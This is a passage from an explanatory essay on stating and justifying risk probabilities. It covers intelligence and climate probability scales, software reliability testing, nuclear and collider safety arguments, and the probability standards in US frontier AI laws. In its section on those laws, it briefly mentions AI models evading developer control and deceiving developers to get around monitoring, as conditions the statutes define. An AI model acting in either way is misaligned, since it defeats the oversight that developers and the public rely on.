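| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45% to 55% |
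| likely | probable | 55% to 80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80% to 95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95% to 99% |

Confidence is separate from probability. The 2007 version told analysts to state their confidence in a judgement and the basis for it. The later text tells them to explain why they are uncertain, for example because their information is old or has gaps, and how far a judgement depends on assumptions. One analyst might think an attack likely on the word of a single informant, and another might think it equally likely after reading the attackers' orders. Both would use the same word from the table, and only the statement of confidence would show the reader how easily the judgement could change. Because that statement is in words, it can't be combined with the probability in the way that a chemical plant's "95% confident" can.

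The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90%, while American intelligence analysts use it for 80% to 95%. An 85% chance is therefore "very likely" in an intelligence report but not in a climate report. The differences are much larger for rare events. "Remote" means at least 1 in 100 to an intelligence analyst, but the FAA's "remote" failure may happen no more than once in 100,000 flight hours, or about once in 10,000 ten-hour flights. The White House calls a spacecraft accident "unlikely" if its probability is at most 1 in 100, whereas intelligence analysts use the word for probabilities at least 20 times as high.

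### Do readers follow the scale?

A published scale helps only if readers know it and set aside their own sense of the words. Budescu, Por and Broomell (2012) asked 556 members of a survey panel to put probabilities on eight expressions from statements about climate change. According to *Legal Standards By The Numbers*, the answers corresponded poorly to the IPCC's definitions. For "very likely", which the IPCC defines as more than 90%, they gave figures between 65% and 75%. In the researchers' experiments, readers understood a risk most accurately when the text gave both words and numbers.

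Some of this variation is sensible. Budescu and Wallsten (1995) observed that the meaning of a probability word depends on the context, the speaker and the listener. "It is likely to snow" suggests a higher figure in Minnesota than in South Carolina, and a patient will take "you will soon recover" more seriously from a doctor than from a neighbour. But this causes trouble in safety cases, because a regulator who already trusts the operator will tend to read the same word as meaning a smaller risk.

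Professional writers also use probability words inconsistently. Merz, Druzdzel and Mazur studied 55 American court opinions from 1951 to 1989 about whether doctors had properly informed their patients. In each case, a doctor had described a risk in words, and the same risk also had a numerical estimate. For some of the words, the estimates varied widely.

An intelligence practitioner in The Cipher Brief gives an accidental example while arguing against the seven-point scale, which he calls restrictive and cumbersome. He complains of having sat through debates about whether something was likely or very likely, when the customer only needed to know that it was "likely, and more than probable". His complaint about wasted time may be fair, but "likely" and "probable" mean the same thing in Directive 203, so his customers would have had to guess that he ranked one word above the other.

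### The bottom of the scale

Probability words are least informative at the low probabilities that safety regulators most need to distinguish. Under the IPCC's definition, an accident is "very likely" not to happen if its probability is below 10%. That includes both an accident with a chance of 1 in 11 and one with a chance of 1 in a billion, though the first is about 90 million times more probable.

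Suppose a company could spend £1 million on a device that would prevent an accident costing £100 million. If the chance of the accident is 1 in 11, the device prevents an expected £9 million of damage and is worth buying. If the chance is 1 in a billion, it prevents an expected 10 pence. A report stating only that the accident was very likely not to happen would be accurate in both cases but would not help the company decide. A British operator making an ALARP decision would have the same problem.

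The lowest band in Directive 203 runs from 1% to 5%, so an analyst has no term for a probability of 1 in 10,000. Calling it "remote" would overstate it at least a hundredfold. Kent's table also had no term for probabilities below about 2%, except impossibility.

These scales suit the questions they are usually used for, such as whether a government will attack its neighbour or whether a region will become drier. Most of the interesting answers lie between 5% and 95%, the range that the bands divide up. A catastrophe can be worth preventing even when its probability is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million, so the steps on a scale for such risks have to be multiples, as the FAA's are. Some AI developers call their own risks "very low" without defining the term, so readers can't tell which kind of scale they have in mind.

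### The case for words

Kent called the colleagues who opposed his table "poets", to distinguish them from "mathematicians" like himself. One of them accused him of giving language a "bogus precision" through artificial definitions. The poets wanted to be able to write that something "may well" be true when they had a hunch but too little evidence to call it probable. Kent thought this suggested odds without admitting it. The poets also pointed out that many readers are poets too, and will miss the exact meaning however carefully the writer defines it. Kent conceded this and said he deplored it. The climate survey supports the poets on this point, but the better results for words and numbers together suggest a remedy that they did not consider.

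Many judges share the poets' doubts. The US Supreme Court has called probable cause "incapable of precise definition or quantification into percentages", because it depends on all the circumstances of a case. Judge Richard Posner wrote in 1988 that numerical probabilities help investors, gamblers and scientists but are unlikely to help a jury. In *Fatico*, Weinstein quoted the medieval philosopher Maimonides, who argued that if judges could punish on a very high probability, some would settle for a slightly lower one, then a lower one, until they were executing people on slight evidence. Maimonides was defending a demand for certainty, which regulators of dangerous technology can't make. His fear also applies at least as much to words as to numbers, since a judge whose threshold has drifted from 95% to 76% can still say "beyond a reasonable doubt" without anyone noticing the change.

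The research summarised in *Legal Standards By The Numbers* suggests that whether people prefer words or numbers depends on whether they are giving or receiving an estimate. Some researchers think people would rather communicate in words, which are often said to feel more natural, but Budescu and Wallsten found that people prefer to receive numbers. The two researchers also found no consensus that numbers are interpreted more accurately. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2000) argued that numbers sharpen the reasoning of the many people who have trouble with statistics, even though that trouble seems to favour words. Less educated readers also disagree more about what the words mean.

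Vague evidence can be described without vague language. An engineer who knows only that a failure probability lies between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 can give that range, and its width shows how little is known. Calling the failure "unlikely" would hide that uncertainty. But an engineer who uses numbers may feel obliged to give a single figure, which readers may mistake for a measurement. After the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman criticised NASA for turning engineers' subjective judgements into numbers while ignoring the historical record, and for arriving at absurdly low estimates of the risk.

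## How sure can anyone be that a probability is very small?

The most direct evidence about a system's failure probability is a record of how often it has failed. A very reliable system may have no recorded failures. A record with no failures supports an upper limit on the probability, which depends on how long the record is, but it doesn't show that the probability is zero.

### The rule of three

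Suppose a plant's emergency shutdown system has the same probability *p* of failing each time the plant needs it, whatever happened before. The chance that it works *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

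*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

Under the rule of three, engineers need about 30,000 demands without a failure to support a claim of 1 in 10,000 per demand with 95% confidence. That number is 3 divided by the claimed probability. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of 4,602 demands without a failure, which support a claim of 1 in 1,000 at that level. If one failure occurs, the 3 for 95% confidence becomes about 4.7, so engineers need some 47,000 demands instead of 30,000 to support the original claim.

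For the aviation figure of one in a billion per flight hour, the rule requires 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Combining the hours of many aircraft helps, but not enough. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours accumulates 60 million hours, which, without a failure, supports a rate of about 1 in 20 million per hour. The manufacturer also needs its evidence before the aircraft carries passengers.

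These figures assume that the tests represent real use. If 1% of real demands are of an unusual kind on which the system fails once in 100 times, those demands alone produce a failure probability of 1 in 10,000. Testers who leave them out will not discover this, however many tests they run. The figures also assume that the test oracle, which is whatever the testers use to decide whether a response was correct, makes no mistakes. If the oracle misses half of all failures, the upper bound doubles.

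Strictly, the 95% in the derivation means that a system exactly at the bound would have a clean record only 5% of the time, not that anyone should be 95% sure the system is below the bound. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, calculated the degree of belief directly with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating beliefs on new evidence. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it an even chance of surviving another 1,000 hours, and a 1 in 10 chance of surviving another 9,000. The observer should also be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3 per 1,000 hours, which agrees with the rule of three. To give the program an even chance of running a billion more hours without failing, the observer would need to have seen it run for a billion hours without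 failing, or to have had very good reasons to trust it beforehand.

### The limits of testing

Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, reached a similar conclusion the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. If testers ran 10,000 copies at once, they would wait 114 years on average to see the first failure.

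Engineers usually correct the faults they find during testing, and Butler and Finelli used data on six programs to extrapolate from the resulting improvement. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first correction to less than 0.1% after the sixth. Extending the trends, they calculated that it would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find the last bug that engineers had to remove to reach the required reliability.

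Progress slows because faults that cause frequent failures show up early, while the remaining ones take longer to find and matter less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A correction can also introduce a new fault. To be sure that it hasn't, testers have to run the corrected program for a long time without a failure.

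Systems that seldom act are easier to test, because a computer can quickly simulate a demand that might take months to arise in service. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a day would need about 16 months of testing to meet the same target if each test took a tenth of a second. They thought few real systems would fit this description, because systems with infrequent inputs usually take longer to process each one. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) revisited the pair's earlier paper and reported that faster computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. With so many tests, the main source of doubt is whether the simulation and the oracle are right.

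Some evidence of reliability doesn't come from testing the system itself. For example, a company may have used the same development method on ten earlier systems, all of which proved as reliable as required. According to Littlewood and Strigini, an observer with no prior opinion of the method should put the chance of another success after *n* successes at (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). For the eleventh system this is 11 in 12, which leaves a chance of about 8% that it will fall short. A mathematical proof can also show that a program matches its specification, but not that the specification describes the world correctly. Combining such evidence with tests allows a stronger claim, though in Littlewood and Strigini's view not one nearly strong enough for the most demanding requirements.

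Butler and Finelli concluded that either regulators had to lower the reliability requirements for software, or everyone had to give up on showing by experiment that software met them. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that nobody had a way to validate extremely high reliability in systems that depend on complex software. Even so, they thought it unreasonable that aviation regulators set numerical requirements for an aircraft's other parts but exempt its software.

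In their later paper, Littlewood and Strigini mention engineers they respect who draw the opposite lesson and consider failure probabilities for software a temptation to self-delusion. Some defenders of aviation practice also argue that, since nobody can demonstrate a failure probability of one in a billion, regulators are right not to ask for it. Littlewood and Strigini reply that people who disagree about which development practices are safer are already disagreeing about how often accidents will happen, so they need probabilities to settle the matter. This is a good reason to state doubts as numbers, but it doesn't give regulators evidence that a probability is that small.

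Many people have cited the 1993 paper as setting a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000, on the reliability anyone can claim for software. Its authors deny this and say the limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone will pay for. British nuclear guidance of the time did set a limit: assessors could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Requirements for whole protection systems have nevertheless become stricter. Sizewell B, licensed in the 1990s, needed a protection system that failed no more than once in 10 million demands. For a later reactor design proposed for Britain, the figure was one in a billion.

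### When the argument may be wrong

Even a long test record supports a small probability only if the rest of the argument is sound. The worst-case formula used for the chemical plant, *x* + *y* − *xy*, shows how much a doubt *x* about a claimed ceiling *y* can matter. For 99% confidence in 1 in 10,000 per demand, it gives

0.01 + 0.0001 − 0.000001 = 0.010099,

or about 1 in 99, roughly a hundred times the claimed ceiling.

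The formula also shows how confident an operator must be in a stronger claim before treating a weaker one as certain. Bishop and colleagues describe how this question arose at Sizewell B, where the main, software-based protection system was originally required to have a failure probability of no more than 1 in 10,000 per demand. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a second line of protection. At one stage, the reasoning seemed to be that reasonable confidence in 1 in 10,000 made it safe to treat 1 in 1,000 as the true figure.

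Bishop and colleagues asked when this reasoning is valid. They found that if an assessor has only a level of confidence in the stronger claim, that confidence must be at least 99.91%. Nobody at Sizewell B said how confident they were, so it was impossible to check whether they met that standard.

A similar problem affects calculations about much rarer disasters. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the chance if the report's argument is sound. Writing *X* for the catastrophe and *A* for the argument being sound, the overall probability is

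P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not *A*) × P(not *A*).

If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the possibility of a flaw adds 1 in a million to the probability of catastrophe. The overall probability is about a thousand times the figure in the report. Unlike the worst-case formula, this calculation does not assume that catastrophe is certain if the argument is flawed.

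Retraction rates offer some evidence on whether a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is realistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws should be higher. But a safety report may get far more checking than an ordinary paper.

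Long arguments provide more opportunities for mistakes. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York started running, physicists considered whether its collisions might create "strange matter" that would turn the whole planet into strange matter too. One analysis put the chance below 2 in a billion per year of operation, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument would be about 0.3%, over a million times the stated annual risk.

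The mismatch can be much larger. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, spoke at a conference in Oxford of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that its Large Hadron Collider would produce a disastrous black hole. If the argument behind that figure has a one in a billion chance of being wrong, and disaster has a one in a billion chance of following if it is, the probability of disaster is 10⁻¹⁸. That is 10²² times the physicist's figure.

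Ord and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that an error could just as well have made the estimate too high. This is true of moderate estimates, but an estimate of one in a billion can rise far more than it can fall. The second is that their reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy it. The third is that their own argument might be flawed. But even someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that it is should raise the estimate from one in a billion to about one in 10 million.

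The chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed is the hardest number to estimate. Ord and colleagues suppose that society would accept an expected 1,000 deaths from the Large Hadron Collider. With 6.5 billion people at risk, the probability of disaster must then be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They think it too bold to assume a value that low without a separate argument.

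Physicists could answer that an error in a proof of safety doesn't create a danger, just as a flawed proof that pencils are safe wouldn't make pencils dangerous. The strength of this reply depends on how much reason there was to expect a disaster before anyone wrote the safety argument. A collider would be dangerous only if several speculative theories were all true. A flaw in the safety case would be much more worrying for an untested chemical plant with a known explosion hazard.

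### Independent arguments

A second argument can reduce the doubt left by the first. Ord and colleagues praise an analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider for combining three arguments. First, several physical theories imply that any black hole would evaporate almost at once. Second, if those theories are wrong, a lasting black hole from the collider would have to lose its electric charge quickly to be dangerous when those made naturally by cosmic rays are harmless. Known physics suggests it could not lose its charge that way. Third, if known physics is wrong about this too, such black holes would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

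The benefit depends on whether the arguments fail independently. If each of two arguments has a 1% chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. If every flaw in one also affects the other, the chance remains 1 in 100. If one flaw in ten is shared, the chance is roughly 1 in 1,000, mostly from the shared flaws.

Software engineers have tested such independence directly. They ask separate teams to write programs for the same task, hoping that a majority vote will override any one program's mistake. In the best-known experiment, which Butler and Finelli describe, researchers ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. Each version failed on an average of 7 in 10,000 inputs, but the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The researchers rejected the hypothesis of independence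 at the 99% confidence level.

Teams can work separately and still produce programs that fail together. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so one program's failure suggests that the input is hard and that another program is likely to fail as well. In an invented example, 1 input in 100 is hard. Each program fails on a tenth of the hard inputs, chosen independently, and never on the easy ones. Each therefore fails on 1 input in 1,000, and multiplying suggests that two programs will fail together once in a million. But the true figure is

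0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001,

which is a hundred times higher.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini's later review, *Modelling software design diversity*, found clear evidence that using several versions can bring some improvement over a single version. But the size of the improvement is hard to establish when failures are rare. Butler and Finelli give an example in which each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If failures were independent, two versions would fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years would probably still reveal no joint failure. Testers might then conclude that the failures were independent and underestimate the risk of joint failure a thousandfold.

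The same problem arose for the two protection systems at Sizewell B. If the main system fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and the plant needs a combined figure of 1 in 10 million, the backup must fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 of the demands on which the main system fails. Testing the backup on ordinary demands can't establish this, because those demands may be unusually difficult. Building the backup from simpler hardware makes a shared software error much less likely, but it doesn't do the same for a shared mistake about what the plant will do in an emergency.

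### Adding tests to an existing belief

The worst-case formula assumes that the system may fail every time if the claim is wrong. A few successful tests rule this out. Bishop and colleagues calculated how much such tests help an assessor who started with a given level of confidence that the failure probability was below 1 in 2,000 per demand. The table converts some of their results to odds.

| Demands without a failure | Worst case, starting with 90% confidence | Worst case, starting with 99% confidence |
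|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 95 |
| 1 | 1 in 37 | 1 in 332 |
| 10 | 1 in 236 | 1 in 1,174 |
| 100 | 1 in 1,122 | 1 in 1,862 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,855 | 1 in 1,984 |

The method finds the most pessimistic set of beliefs that agrees with both the initial confidence and the test results. After 50 successes, for instance, the system cannot be one that always fails. The most damaging possibility left is a failure probability of about 1 in 50, because a higher one would probably have caused a failure in the tests and a lower one would do less harm. For the earlier claim of 1 in 10,000 with 99% confidence, 50 successful demands reduce the worst case from 1 in 99 to about 1 in 5,800, and 1,000 reduce it to about 1 in 9,600.

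This makes modest claims much easier to support, but the worst case never falls below the figure in the original claim. An assessor who began by claiming 1 in 2,000 can't reach 1 in 10,000, even after a million successful tests, because the most pessimistic beliefs put the failure probability at exactly 1 in 2,000. To support a lower figure, the assessor has to say more about how likely the lower values are.

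Assessors can allow some chance that the system contains no faults at all. Bishop and colleagues think experts might find this more natural than judging whether a complex system fails once in a million demands or once in 10 million. For example, an assessor might believe that a very simple program with a formal proof could be completely right. But the result depends heavily on that initial belief. Suppose an assessor has 99% confidence in the original claim and sees 1,000 demands without a failure. The worst-case probability of failure per demand is about 1 in 2,400 if the assessor initially gave perfection a 10% chance, and about 1 in 31,000 if they gave it 90%. The tests are the same in both cases, so the operator still has to justify the initial belief with other evidence.

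Another restriction is that the most pessimistic beliefs for one question may not be the most pessimistic for another. For example, an assessor can't calculate the chance that the system will survive the next 1,000 demands just by multiplying out a bound on the probability that it fails at the next one.

### Engineering margins

A bridge designer can allow for error by making the bridge strong enough to carry several times the expected load. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this works for many physical structures because engineers know which stresses matter, and a structure that survives a severe stress will normally survive a milder one. The same reasoning doesn't hold for software, which tends to fail on particular combinations of events. A program that handles 10,000 messages a second may still crash on a single message with an unusual date.

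Gradual improvement is another source of confidence in physical engineering. A manufacturer can replace the weakest part of a proven design, test the new part thoroughly, and reasonably expect the machine to become more reliable. This can fail, because strengthening one part of a structure may shift the strain to another part that can't bear it. Large software systems can reach a stage where a correction is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

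Designers can still reduce how much they need to know about the software, for example by separating the safety functions from the rest and keeping them simple. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* recommends limiting the number of interacting components in a single reliability model. An operator can also design the plant so that the software's probability of failure only has to be as low as 1 in 1,000, and a separate mechanical device provides the rest of the required reliability. This replaces one untestable claim with two that may be testable, although the operator still has to show that the software and the device won't fail together.

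### Calculating confidence in a whole argument

A safety case may contain hundreds of claims, and researchers have proposed methods for combining confidence in each claim into a single figure for the whole case. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve of these methods for NASA. Five used Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how the probability of one claim depends on others. Six tracked uncertainty separately from belief and disbelief, and one used weighted averages.

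For each of the twelve methods, Graydon and Holloway first tried to reproduce the inventors' own example, and they succeeded for ten. They then looked for a similar argument on which the method would give an implausible answer, keeping the original weights and inputs where they could so that nobody could blame the result on misuse. They found at least one such counterexample for nine methods. They listed an empirical assessment by the inventors for only two. The inventors mostly relied on an example that gave a plausible result.

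An average can mislead. One of the methods based on Bayesian networks calculates confidence that a computation is correct as a weighted average of confidence in its specification and confidence in a proof that the software meets the specification. If the two have equal weight, the proof is perfect, and the specification is certainly wrong, the method gives 50% confidence in software that does the wrong thing.

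A counterexample shows that a method sometimes fails, but doesn't show how often it would mislead an experienced assessor. Graydon and Holloway accept this, but say that the inventors must show that their methods work, through controlled experiments or studies of past projects. Without such evidence, Graydon and Holloway advise against recommending the methods as part of the basis for deciding whether to put a critical system into service.

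In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2026) say their new method avoids these counterexamples. Among other tools, it uses Fréchet bounds, which limit the probability of a combination of claims without assuming that they are independent. If a conclusion needs 20 claims to be true and an assessor is 99% confident in each, the bound guarantees only 80% confidence in all of them together. To guarantee 99% overall, the assessor would need 99.95% confidence in each. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend such calculations to supplement logical review and deliberate attempts to find objections, which remain their main tests of an argument. Avoiding known counterexamples is an improvement, but it isn't the kind of trial Graydon and Holloway asked for.

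### Estimates and experience

The best test of a method for estimating risk would be to compare many of its past estimates with what happened. This is difficult for rare disasters, because even a badly wrong estimate may go undetected for decades. The analyst described earlier is 90% sure that a reactor's core damage frequency is 2 in 100,000 a year, but sees a 10% chance that it is 1 in 1,000. If 100 such reactors run for ten years without core damage, the analyst should reduce the 10% only to about 4%. If core damage occurs once in that time, the analyst should raise the 10% to about 68%.

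Engineers have even less experience to draw on in spaceflight. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that there were no large statistical trials before the loss of *Challenger*, and that probabilities in risk management often have to come from experts' qualitative judgements. By the rule of three, even 100 consecutive launches without an accident would support only the claim that the risk per launch is below about 3 in 100. Any much lower estimate had to rest on engineering analysis and judgement, which made Feynman's complaint that NASA had disguised judgements as numbers so serious.

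Experts have made wrong predictions even when they knew the stakes were high. Ord and colleagues describe the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, which its designers expected to release the energy of 4 to 8 million tons of TNT. It released 15 million. The designers understood the relevant physics, but their model left out a reaction, involving one form of lithium, that supplied most of the energy. Fallout irradiated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew. The designers were predicting the size of an explosion, not the probability of an accident, but the example shows how one omission can make an expert calculation badly wrong.

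The safety argument for the New York collider was wrong, but its conclusion may well have been right. The collider's safety report relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions. Five years after the collider started, two researchers pointed out that people could only observe a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival was weaker evidence than it seemed. They corrected for this and still calculated a risk below one in a trillion a year.

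After the regulators licensed Sizewell B, engineers ran extensive tests of the reactor's main protection software under realistic conditions. Bishop and colleagues report that the results supported the estimate of 1 in 1,000 with high confidence. The regulators had accepted a claim modest enough to test, unlike the claims about the collider.

Three cases can't show how often risk estimates are wrong, and people are more likely to remember the failures. Engineers could collect better statistics on the smaller claims that make up a safety case, because they can check those much sooner than an estimate of a disaster's probability. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting such statistics, even on something as basic as how often a property that engineers have "proved" about a program turns out to be false.

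## What standards do AI laws set for developers?

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois define "catastrophic risk" in almost the same words. They specify how severe a catastrophe has to be, but set no maximum probability for it. Large developers have to write, publish and follow their own safety rules, but they don't have to convince a regulator that a model is safe before releasing it. The European Union goes further by requiring developers of the most powerful models to assess how likely serious harm is, but it also lets them decide how much risk is acceptable.

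### "Foreseeable and material"

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

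The Act does not define "foreseeable" or "material". In ordinary legal usage, a harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person could have anticipated it, which indicates little about its probability. A lightning strike on a particular house, for example, is foreseeable but very unlikely. "Material" presumably excludes trivial risks, but readers could disagree about whether a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 60 people is trivial. Justice Stevens used two numbers to illustrate a "significant" risk in the benzene case, but SB 53 has no such illustration of a "material" one.

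The severity threshold also has a gap, because it applies to each incident separately. If a model helped 100 unrelated criminals poison ten people each, it would have contributed to 1,000 poisonings, but no single incident would pass the threshold of 50.

The amended version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition. The original bill required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Intelligence analysts and the FAA use "probable" for very different likelihoods. The amended wording is no more exact, but it should cover more cases, since a risk can be foreseeable and material without being probable.

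Illinois also copied the definition in SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, count it as the third state law of this kind. Similar bills exist in Michigan and Massachusetts, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus on regulating frontier AI through published safety frameworks. As of December 2026, however, only California's main duties bind developers. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), and Illinois's duties to publish a framework and undergo audits start a year later.

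### Standards that developers write for themselves

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what precautions it takes when a model reaches one, and how it reviews those precautions before releasing the model. New York's law requires this description to be "in detail". Neither law sets the thresholds or requires a particular level of safety.

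The standard of adequacy is therefore largely whatever the company has promised. Suppose one company's framework rules out releasing any model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, while another's only requires senior managers to discuss such a model. If both companies release such models, the first has broken the law, but the second may have complied with it. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for a repeat violation in New York. A cautious lawyer might advise the first company to promise less, which it could legally do if it published the weaker framework and a justification within 30 days.

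Publication is supposed to discourage this, because customers, journalists and politicians can see what each company has promised. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to securities regulation, which makes companies disclose risks but leaves investors to judge them. Disclosure works better for investors, who mainly risk their own money, than for people whom an AI-assisted attack might harm, who may not be the developer's customers.

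Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results, when they release a model. They may express the results as probabilities, in words or as test scores. All three states also prohibit a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, unless it was reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith. This prohibition is the closest the state laws come to regulating probability language, and it may encourage vague wording. If a company's analysts believe a risk is 1 in 1,000, a published figure of 1 in a million obviously contradicts them, whereas the state would have to establish what "very low" meant before it could show that the phrase was misleading.

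Only California's Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53, and would normally have to prove the violation. The Act explicitly assigns the burden of proof only in whistleblower cases. An employee who claims retaliation must show by a "preponderance of the evidence" that whistleblowing contributed to the company's action. The company must then show by "clear and convincing evidence," a stricter standard, that it would have acted the same way anyway. The Act does not specify how sure anyone must be that a model is safe.

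New York and Illinois also set a level of confidence for reporting incidents. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to form a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred. California allows 15 days from discovering the incident. Critical safety incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk, so a developer may have to report before anyone is hurt.

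### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

California nearly adopted a stricter standard in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. *AISN #63*, an AI safety newsletter, describes SB 53 as the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047. An earlier version of SB 1047 required developers to have a safety protocol that provided "reasonable assurance" that they would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. Amendments in August 2024 replaced this with a duty to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing such a model.

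Reasonable assurance and reasonable care impose different duties. Reasonable assurance concerns the result, so the developer must have grounds for believing that the model's risk is not unreasonable. Under reasonable care, the ordinary test for negligence, a court looks at the developer's conduct and asks whether it took the precautions a careful developer would have taken.

A company might run every test experts know of to find out whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon. Half the results might suggest that it could and half that it couldn't. The company would have been careful, but it couldn't give much assurance about the model's risk. Under the earlier wording, it would probably have had to hold the model back or add safeguards until the doubt was resolved. Under the later wording, it could argue that a careful company would have released the model with the same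 precautions.

The change would also have affected the burden of proof. A developer that must provide assurance has to argue that its system is safe, much as an operator does in a safety case. But someone who sues a developer for lack of care normally has to show what the developer should have done differently. This is difficult in a new industry, where few precautions are standard and developers know the most about them.

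The amendment was defensible, though. Courts have long experience of judging reasonable care but have never had to judge reasonable assurance about an AI model. If nobody can give such assurance for any advanced model, requiring it amounts to a ban. California also had no detailed rules like those that show applicants for US nuclear licences how to provide reasonable assurance.

SB 53 contains neither duty. Its opening findings state that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, but the operative sections impose no general duty of care. Within two years, a requirement for assurance had become a requirement for care and then a non-binding finding. SB 53 leaves other laws in place, and those may still impose a duty of care. The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill from 2025, would make developers liable when their "failure to exercise reasonable care"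 causes harm, according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025).

### What an auditor's assurance covers

Auditors give "reasonable assurance" another meaning, and the two are easy to confuse now that Illinois requires audits of AI developers. ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking information other than historical financial accounts, distinguishes reasonable assurance from limited assurance, without attaching a percentage to either. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives a positive opinion, such as "the company complied with its policy in all material respects". For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk of being wrong, and reports only whether they found anything suggesting that the company did not comply.

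Auditors and nuclear regulators therefore have reasonable assurance of different things. A nuclear regulator must have reasonable assurance that a reactor adequately protects the public, whereas an auditor has it about whether a statement is accurate or a company met stated criteria, which may be lax. For example, a developer's framework might allow it to release any model that scores below 80% on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons. If the developer releases a model that scores 75%, an auditor can repeat the test, check the records and conclude with reasonable assurance that the developer followed its framework. That conclusion would be correct even if experts think that models become dangerous at 50%.

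The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* doesn't specify either level of assurance in its audit provisions. It requires an annual audit "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and a report on whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section on frameworks and transparency. The first phrase comes from financial auditing, where a full audit provides reasonable assurance, so an auditor could infer that the Act requires the higher level. But the Act leaves this open, so two auditors could do very different amounts of work before signing.

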